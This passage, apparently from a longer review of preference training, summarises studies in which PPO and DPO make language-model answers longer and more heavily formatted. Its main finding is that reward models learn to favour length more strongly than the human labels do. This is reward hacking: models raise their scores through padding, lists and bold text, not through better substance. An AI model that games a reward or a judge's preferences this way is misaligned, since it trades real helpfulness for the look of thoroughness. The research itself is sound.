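To calculate the third row, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much PPO raised the average reward within each bin. They then divided the weighted average of these gains by the total gain. The rest of the gain came from longer responses. On WebGPT and Stack, few responses from before and after PPO had similar lengths, so the comparison is less certain. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept WebGPT responses much shorter, the shares were 15%, 57% and 19%. The calculation also counts any useful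 detail that comes with greater length as an effect of length.

For the last row, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

This length reward matched the ordinary one almost exactly. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but that does not fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight SFT responses produced even longer text on WebGPT and RLCD, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons, so PPO must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and so pushed the model towards more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the length reward did worse on all three datasets.

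To find the source of the extra length, they first changed PPO by strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards, penalising length or leaving out long responses. Some runs failed to train. In the others, responses were usually shorter than with ordinary PPO but always longer than the SFT model's.

They then balanced the preference data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09. Responses shrank to 148 tokens, below the SFT model's 203, and beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. Balancing failed on the other two datasets. On WebGPT the reward model became little better than guessing, and on RLCD its scores still depended strongly on length.

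Singhal and colleagues conclude that the bias toward length comes mainly from the reward models. The labels favoured longer responses only mildly. In WebGPT, the longer response won 55.7% of the time, but the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and their most confident predictions tended to follow length even when they were wrong. PPO then made the responses even longer.

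DPO has a similar effect without a separate reward model. In *Beyond "Just Style"*, Lambert prints answers from two checkpoints of Tülu 3 70B to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The SFT model wrote four plain paragraphs. The DPO model gave similar information in roughly twice as many words, with numbered lists, bold labels and separate sections on applications and challenges, although its developers had used a version of DPO meant to control length. Lambert attributes this to people often finding longer answers more thorough or trustworthy when they judge them quickly. He also notes that Llama 3's chat models did very well on Arena with fairly succinct answers, so length is not the only way to please users.

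Formatting habits also tend to change together. When Bhalla and colleagues applied their repairs to one habit that DPO on Dolci had strengthened, such as bold text, the model usually also produced fewer tables, emojis, dashes or horizontal lines. Most of their detectors seem to respond to a general style rather than a single habit. Detectors built from sparse autoencoder features were more selective but reduced the target habit less.

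One pair of answers cannot show how common a difference is, but the Tülu 3 checkpoints are public, so anyone can repeat Lambert's comparison with thousands of prompts to measure how much length and formatting each stage adds. Finding out whether the labels or the reward model is responsible requires the preference data and further training, as in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. Outsiders could measure how long a closed model's answers are and whether users vote for longer ones, but could not tell whether the model learned to write long answers from SFT examples or from preference training.
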